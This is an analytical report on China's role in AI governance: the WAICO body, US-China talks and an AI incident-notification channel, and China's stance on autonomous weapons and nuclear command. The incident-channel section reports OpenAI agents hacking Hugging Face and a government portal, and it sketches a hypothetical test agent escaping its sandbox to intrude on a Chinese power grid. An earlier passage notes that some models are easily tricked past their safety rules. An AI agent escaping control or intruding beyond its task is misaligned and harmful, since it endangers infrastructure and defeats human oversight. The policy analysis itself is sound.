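Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks the critics are right about China's intentions but WAICO's actual work complements the UN's. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers instead of boycotting it. That seems sensible while WAICO has so few powers, because observers could see early whether it was writing its own standards.

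WAICO competes more obviously with Western-led bodies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, describes it in DigiChina as a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Some Chinese analysts see a similar contest. The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute contrasts a Chinese path of openness, based on WAICO, with an American one of export controls and exclusive groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. But countries can join both the Global Partnership and WAICO, as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have done.

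### Does it spread Chinese standards and technology?

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that as China's approach to AI governance spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs. For example, if a Chinese course taught Zambian officials to evaluate AI models using Chinese tests, Zambia might later require those tests for any model that a government hospital buys. American developers would then have to pay for extra work to pass tests that Chinese developers had already passed.

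Blablová expects the influence to come mainly through the technology itself. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model takes on some of the choices made by the model's developers, such as which questions the model refuses to answer. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones. WAICO could therefore make AI safer if it persuaded Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously.

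MOFCOM's promise of easier technology exports among WAICO members is the best evidence that China wants to use the organisation in this way. The promise gives governments a commercial reason to join that the UN cannot match.

There are also reasons to doubt that WAICO will make much difference. Chinese models had spread around the world before it existed because they were cheap and anyone could download them. Schaefer notes that China's previous attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been very successful, although she considers this offer more attractive than most. Countries that use China's open-weight models also depend on it only to a limited extent, since they can modify the models and keep running them if relations with Beijing worsen.

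China may not earn much from wider use of its models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that developers can't charge a lasting premium for something that anyone can download. But the Chinese government doesn't need to profit from the models, so it could still find influence over standards worth the expense.

### Why governments joined

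Governments that signed the agreement talk mostly about access to technology and seldom answer the charge that they are adopting Chinese standards. Kazakhstan's government said in an explanation of the draft agreement, published by Mail.ru News, that it wanted a place to exchange good practice, build up its AI capabilities and narrow the technology gap. It also named common approaches to standards as one of WAICO's purposes, so it evidently didn't regard them as a threat. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

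Yet Kazakhstan has also joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, a statement on AI cooperation and economic security signed in Washington. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both documents, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan's participation in both is a better reply to the critics than anything in the speeches, because it shows that a founding member of WAICO can still work with the United States.

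Iran has fewer alternatives. Its officials told the Beijing summit that all countries should have affordable access to AI models and computing power. They also proposed a WAICO department for AI ethics, which they say some members liked. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, a science official, described cooperation with China as an exchange in which China has the technology and Iran has skilled people and uses for it.

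American policy may be making WAICO more attractive. Blablová thinks China can look like the steadier partner after Washington's abrupt policy changes, including its brief licence requirement for foreign users of Anthropic's models. In November the United States also imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all founding members of WAICO. China can't supply those countries with equivalent chips, but it can offer them models that run on the chips they already have.

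## What has China agreed with the United States on AI safety?

Although China says AI governance belongs at the United Nations, in 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments did not agree to limit or slow AI development. They have not published a definition of an incident, and neither appears to have confirmed that the round of talks due in November took place.

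| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed AI risks; protested against American restrictions | Discussed AI risks; raised China's misuse of AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue | The two sides would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "AI Dialogue", with the next round "in" November; an incident channel | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next round "by" November; an incident channel |
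| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control | Nothing in writing by the next day; Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, then head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American one.

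The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint statement. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions against its AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round of talks.

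The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would agree on an AI "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Five days later Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments. In the remarks reported by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he mentioned both developing and governing AI, but not non-state actors.

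That difference in emphasis has lasted. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation" and jointly discuss global rules (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). American officials have mostly described the narrower goal of preventing accidents and attacks.

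Little happened over the summer, and in July Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the governments had announced few details. Chow also quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, who argued that talks were worthwhile because they would show Washington where Chinese AI was heading and help it understand China's vulnerabilities. Such remarks give Chinese officials, who can also read them, a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

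### Washington, September 2026

The first session of the new dialogue took place during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations with the United States, and Bessent arranged it as part of those consultations, according to a Ministry of Commerce statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. A Chinese diplomat and American security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva.

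Washington appears to have proposed the incident channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the United States had suggested a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi arrived on a state visit three days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published as the visit ended, noted that the presidents had not reached a formal agreement on AI. On 26 September the two governments published separate lists of results.

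*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' lists of what they agreed, which nearly match. Both governments say they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

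The two governments also disagree about what to call the technology. The White House said both countries would replace "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing's version uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials have kept using that term. The difference doesn't harm the talks, but it is an early example of one government announcing an agreement that the other doesn't follow.

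### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS issued its remote-access rule. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). According to the Chinese summary, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account by the following day (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

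The American version therefore comes from interviews and press conferences. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that includes it.

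Trump did not explain what the guardrails were. At the same summit he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two remarks would be compatible if he were willing to accept a few rules agreed with China alone. Beijing has announced nothing that matches either the guardrails or the regulations, so for now they are known only from Trump's account of a conversation.

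### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear public evidence that the talks took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations, but it did not quote an official about the date. Three days later, a caption beside Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month.

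Neither government appears to have published an account of a session on 27 November, a list of participants or any result. Bessent and He would presumably have led it, as they did in September. On 1 December, four days after the planned date, MOFCOM answered the American warning about China's new decrees. United Daily News's detailed account of the reply mentions no recent AI talks. This is only weak evidence that the session did not happen, because MOFCOM had no need to mention it. The session may have taken place privately, or the two governments may have postponed it.

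At the Shenzhen summit, the presidents spent an hour on topics ranging from farm exports to Taiwan, which left little time for the technical questions that officials had put off until November. An American official could still argue that the summit was itself the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times read the White House's wording in September.

Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes those questions. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, and it cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They said time had been short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account lists three subjects:

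- how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't;
- how to include China fully in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The second item goes further than anything Washington has said in public, because failing to report would have consequences. But Yuyuan Tantian doesn't say what those consequences might be, and a social media post commits China to much less than a ministry statement would.

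Bessent said in a speech in early November that the United States wanted the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri similarly proposes in Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That subject would be more ambitious than incidents, because it concerns preventing accidents as well as reporting them.

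### What the incident channel is for

Bessent says the channel will let either government promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Its main value would be to prevent misunderstandings. An AI agent can break into a foreign computer system without anyone ordering it to, and the victim may take this for a deliberate attack. In July 2026, for example, about 700 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government data portal.

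Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from the test environment and uses a password someone left online to enter the network of a power company in Jiangsu. Chinese engineers notice an intruder mapping the systems that control the substations, and the traffic comes from an American cloud provider. An American military operation could look much the same.

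If the channel works, the American side reports that the intruder is an escaped test agent, gives the internet addresses it used, and says the laboratory will shut it down at 2.40. If the addresses match the engineers' records and the activity stops at 2.40, the sender evidently controls the intruder. The engineers can't confirm that the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence agency caught in the act could send the same message. But they have a reason to wait before retaliating, and time to ask questions.

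The example also shows how much the governments have left undecided. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end.

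An agent inside a power company's network would surely count as a reportable incident. It is less clear whether a laboratory should report an agent that only read a badly protected customer database and left. A low threshold would send both governments too many trivial reports, while a high one would let each avoid disclosing embarrassing cases. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and threats to national security, but whether the Jiangsu case fits either description depends on what the agent was doing, which is not yet known.

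He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are economic officials who can set up a channel, but neither is an obvious person to judge at short notice whether an intrusion is an act of war. China's cyber regulator, security services and armed forces would all have an interest in the message, and no public document specifies which of them would receive it. The American government also can't report an escape until it hears about it, so the laboratory has to act quickly too, but Lim and Kok point out that the plan leaves out the private sector.

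The Chinese engineers would want to know how the agent got in. A stolen password would be easy to disclose. But if the agent had found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the Chinese government could use a full explanation to break into American companies that use the software. The two sides could agree to send only a brief warning at first and give technical details after the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

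Chinese open-weight models raise a further problem, because someone in a third country could download one and use it to attack an American hospital without the Chinese developer or government knowing. Bessent claimed in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which OpenAI's incidents plainly contradict. But if even a fair number of attacks do, the Chinese government will often have nothing to report, and the US government will have to decide whether to believe that.

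### What the 1972 agreement suggests

The American and Soviet navies had a similar problem during the Cold War. Their warships followed each other closely, sometimes collided, and occasionally pointed their weapons at one another. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two governments told their captains to keep clear of each other's formations, banned simulated attacks, and agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres, without either side having to give up any ships. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

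Graylin and colleagues report that participants at a July 2026 session in Shanghai proposed the agreement as a model for AI. The participants argued that China and the United States don't need a common law on AI and could start with a shared vocabulary, including a list of incident types, a standard report form, and thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent. Graylin considers the precedent useful because the agreement's two parties were adversaries and expected to remain so.

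Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a similar case for the incident channel. He told The Straits Times that it requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He wants named contact points, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents.

The comparison is weaker in that a warship flies a flag and has a captain who takes orders from a government, while an AI agent may belong to a company, can be hard to trace, and has no officer on board to answer a signal. The 1972 agreement's yearly meeting of specialists transfers best, since they could review past incidents calmly and improve the rules.

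China and the United States already hold talks on military safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Their navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing suspended these meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

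China's record of answering emergency calls is worse. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel wouldn't help the power company's engineers if Chinese officials chose not to answer because they were angry or waiting for instructions. Regular test messages would at least show whether anyone was monitoring the channel.

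### Has Beijing tied the talks to chips?

Beijing brought up American restrictions in the AI talks of 2024. It is less clear whether it did so in 2026, because about the September session, MOFCOM said only that the two sides had exchanged views on risks and benefits. In May, Sun had recommended leaving chip exports to separate meetings because this might "help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun is an academic, but the published record since then is consistent with his advice.

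The separation between chip controls and the AI safety talks is thin, because Vice Premier He and Bessent handle both. When they spoke by video on 6 November, together with the US trade representative, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" over recent American trade restrictions (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). The Chinese summary of the call does not mention AI. Vice Premier He could easily slow the safety talks to show displeasure about chips, without announcing that one depends on the other.

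No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that progress on AI safety depends on chips, and Beijing seems to have treated the two issues separately so far. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, yet China still held the first session less than two weeks later. Xi called for more coordination on AI risks three days after the remote-access rule. Beijing has broken off talks in protest before, as it did with arms control in 2024. If China cancelled the 27 November session because of the rule, this assessment will need to change.

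China may value the talks partly because they help keep relations with Trump friendly. Alicia García Herrero of Natixis told NDTV that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option to do that. Trump gave this view some support before leaving for Shenzhen. When asked about his officials' disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

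The benefits have been modest. BIS issued the remote-access rule the same day Trump made that remark. Neither Trump's opening statement to Xi nor the Chinese summary of their meeting mentioned chips, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in US policy on H200 sales, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*.

### What Chinese contacts asked for

In July, Graylin asked people in Shanghai what China wanted from the United States, and ranked their answers by how often and how strongly they gave them. Their top request was to remove companies from American sanctions, export control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Several people said tariffs no longer bothered them much.

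Access to TSMC's factories came up as a more realistic request than access to the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody asked for Huawei's removal from the lists, because the company has privately accepted that its listing is permanent. In return, Graylin's contacts offered joint investment and said Beijing was willing to press Chinese companies to export less aggressively.

The requests came up in private conversations with an American visitor, and no ministry has presented them as terms for a safety agreement. They are still informative, because the people who made them put commercial relief first and asked for nothing that would make AI safer. Graylin proposes removing a few non-sensitive companies as a conditional trial that Washington could reverse. The obvious objection is that the United States would give up a real restriction in exchange for goodwill. The trial would make more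 sense if China gave something verifiable in return, such as an agreed format for incident reports.

Even then, trust would be a problem, because the same contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. China's complaint that the remote-access rule broke the presidents' understanding will have strengthened that doubt, whether or not the complaint is fair.

### Would more chips make Chinese AI safer?

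Safety testing takes relatively little compute, although some of Graylin's contacts blamed chip controls for its poor quality. Running a model takes about two arithmetic steps per active parameter for each token, a third of what training on that token takes. If Alibaba ran a million test conversations of 10,000 tokens each on its Qwen model with 95 billion active parameters, it would need about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly one ten-thousandth of what the largest Chinese training runs use. A hundred H200s working at a tenth of their peak speed could finish in a little over two days.

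A company can rent that many chips abroad and stay well under the remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H200s. Thorough testing may need many rounds, and each test of an agent can use millions of tokens. The actual cost could therefore be many times higher, but it would still be small compared with the cost of building the model.

Chinese engineers spend much of their effort adapting models to domestic chips, and a laboratory that is struggling to catch up may cut its safety work first. This is a better version of the argument and it is plausible, but Graylin's other findings count against it. He reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome. More chips alone would not change that attitude. OpenAI has far more compute than any Chinese laboratory, but that did not prevent its agents from breaking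 into Hugging Face.

Washington could test the claim cheaply by offering Chinese laboratories supervised computing time for safety tests only. If they refused, that would suggest they wanted more chips mainly for other purposes.

### Is China trying to slow American AI?

Trump, conversely, has accused China of trying to hold back American AI. On 26 September, the day the governments announced the dialogue, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*). By late November he was promising to work with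 Xi on "reasonable regulations".

Trump offered no evidence that Beijing had asked for a shared limit on training, although China has a motive to want one because it would hurt the United States more. An agreement on the subjects that Yuyuan Tantian listed for November would require governments to define risks and report accidents, but laboratories could keep training models as fast as before. Guo did not endorse a slowdown when a journalist asked him about one in September.

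The calls in September to slow down AI development came mainly from Americans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay on 12 September, and also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent said that American laboratories were responsible for their agents' behaviour and could slow their research whenever they liked.

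Beijing has objected to measures that might prevent it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says China sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. Each government thus suspects the other of wanting to hold it back. Beijing can cite four years of chip controls and Sullivan's statement that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. Trump's suspicion is based on what China would gain from a slowdown, though China has not publicly proposed one.

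## What limits on military AI does China support?

China says it supports a treaty banning one narrow class of autonomous weapons, and Xi has agreed with an American president that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China would let each government set its own rules for most other military uses of AI. It signed the first international declaration on military AI but not the two that followed, and it usually abstains when the UN votes on autonomous weapons.

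Lethal autonomous weapons, which opponents call "killer robots", select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

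### From a ban on use to two categories

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons "to fill the legal gap", according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. China's model was the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids governments to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not expressly forbid developing or making them.

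China's next paper, in April 2018, left out support for a protocol. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation still said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only use, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, because a ban on use would have let China keep developing, building and stockpiling the weapons.

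China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which governments would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It lists five basic features of an unacceptable weapon:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
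- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

China had already used these five features in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* explains. In 2022 it used them to identify the weapons it would ban, again citing the blinding laser protocol as a model.

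In China's view, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the law of armed conflict.

### How narrow is the ban?

China proposes to prohibit only weapons that have all five features, so a weapon with four of them would not be banned. The table applies China's criteria to four versions of a hypothetical armed drone that an army sends to search an area for enemy tanks for three hours.

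| Version of the drone | Lethal | Autonomous | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Evolving | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses which tanks to attack; an operator can call it off | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No | No |
| The same, but without a radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No radio link; attacks anyone and anything it finds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same, but also learns in flight and acquires abilities nobody expected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

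China's ban would add little to existing law. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so using the third version is already illegal, and using the fourth would be too. Few commanders would want the fourth anyway, because it might attack their own troops.

Armies have a much better reason to want the second version, because an enemy can jam a radio link. Under China's criteria, it is neither unacceptable, because it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn, nor acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* interprets China as allowing any weapon that doesn't have all five features, provided that human involvement is "appropriate". Someone would then have to decide how much involvement is appropriate for a drone that nobody can contact.

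The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a much wider ban than China does, covering all autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects. It would ban an autonomous drone that hunts soldiers, while China would allow the drone as long as its operator could call it off.

Canada raised a different objection when governments discussed the paper in 2022. It asked whether China's emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. China argues in the paper that the convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that discussing non-lethal weapons would depart from its purpose.

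China's proposals for acceptable weapons are looser. It wants training for the people who build and use them, human involvement throughout a weapon's life, and exchanges of experience between governments. But each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out, and the paper provides for no outside checks.

Chinese officials have since described the limit more broadly. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, said in May 2026 that China opposed both developing and using lethal weapons that lack human control. He also said people should keep the final decision over weapon systems, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. Read literally, this goes further than the 2018 ban on use and would rule out the second drone. But Meng was answering questions at a conference,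 while the 2022 criteria are China's formal proposal.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly votes on its non-binding resolutions about military AI in two stages. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approves a draft, and the full Assembly then adopts it.

| Date and body | Subject | For–against–abstained | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Abstained | For |
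| 1 December 2025, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| 1 December 2025, Assembly | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |
| 1 December 2025, Assembly | Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Probably for | Against |
| October 2026, First Committee | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Against |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2025 figures from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the latest figures from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China's vote on the general resolution is an inference, because the UN's summary lists only the countries that voted against or abstained, and China is not among them. That resolution arranged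 informal discussions in Geneva and was the least demanding of the five.

China does not appear to have published an explanation of its abstentions. The closest thing is its October 2025 speech to the First Committee (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). In it, China called the weapons convention the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". It wanted governments to agree first on what counts as an autonomous weapon and which weapons the rules would cover.

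China's preference for the convention could explain why it abstained in 2023, when the resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views separately. Russia voted against that resolution partly because it thought the text would undermine the convention's expert group. But the 2025 resolution supported the convention's work, asking its members to finish it "with a view to future negotiations". That year, China more likely objected to the prospect of negotiations or thought it premature.

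Other governments were more open about their reasons. The United States said one of the 2025 resolutions risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

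By September 2026 the convention's expert group had met for 30 days over three years. On 4 September it agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced last-minute changes and the removal of important paragraphs.

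China welcomed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, China hoped the November conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. China did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty. Austria, speaking just before China, had said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

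This agreement weakens China's case for waiting. In 2025 China wanted consensus on a working description of the weapons before negotiations. The expert group then produced a description that China accepted, but a month later China abstained on a resolution calling for negotiations. China could reasonably reply that describing a weapon doesn't settle which weapons to ban. It hasn't said what else would have to happen before conditions are mature.

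The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, while the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Russia delayed the agenda by objecting to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

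Campaigners mainly blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the mandate, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The press reported little about what China did. China could have blocked the outcome, so it must at least have been willing to accept it. The outcome also fits what China asked for in September, because work continues by consensus inside the convention and the legal question remains open.

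### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on military AI. Like the civilian AI summits, they have produced only voluntary declarations. China and the United States both signed the first declaration, the Call to Action issued in The Hague that February. The signatories promised to use military AI in line with international law and said that humans must remain responsible for decisions.

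China attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its Blueprint for Action. Roughly 60 countries did, including the United States. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but China and the United States did not.

The Seoul text was more specific than the one from The Hague. For example, it called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. That clause may have contributed to China's refusal, but China may have had other reasons, such as its preference for the UN. Since 2023, the United States had also been promoting its own declaration on military AI, which China has not joined.

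### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi accepted a narrower commitment when he met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. He agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House announced this, and China's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

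The presidents' statement covers the decision to launch, but AI could influence that decision much earlier. Suppose software that combines satellite and radar data tells Chinese commanders that missiles are approaching and will land in 15 minutes. If Xi then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if the software has mistaken something harmless for an attack.

The Assembly's resolution of December 2025 addressed this problem by demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI within it. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. The other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) voted against, as did Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

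China has accepted human control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it has twice declined to endorse texts that extend human control to the systems supporting that decision. One plausible reason is secrecy, since accepting the wider rule might invite questions about a government's warning systems. Neither the Lima statement nor the resolution includes a means of verification.

### The understanding that Bessent described

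If Treasury Secretary Bessent's account is right, Xi and Trump reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

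In the same interview, Bessent also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under this narrower version, a general could approve a landing at dawn and 2,000 drones could then choose their own targets all day, without a human taking part in each decision to attack. Both countries could also build and use all four drones in the table.

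VOA found that no written statement included the understanding, but the leaders did agree on other sensitive wording. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They may have lacked time to draft similar language on AI, or one side may not have wanted it in writing.

Bessent's account is much weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published. It is an American official's summary of a private conversation, and China has not confirmed its terms. The account is still believable, because human control of weapons has been Chinese policy for years.

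### What the Chinese military is building

China's paper about acceptable and unacceptable weapons is dated August 2022. That October, Xi told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater drones and robotic ground vehicles.

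A parade doesn't show how much a weapon can do by itself. An uncrewed aircraft that needs a person to approve every shot would look the same from the outside as one that doesn't. There is no clear public evidence that China has deployed a weapon that chooses human targets by itself, but a military would probably keep such a capability secret.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Liao worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. A commander who got 200 suggested targets an hour would have 18 seconds for each, too little time to check much before approving it.

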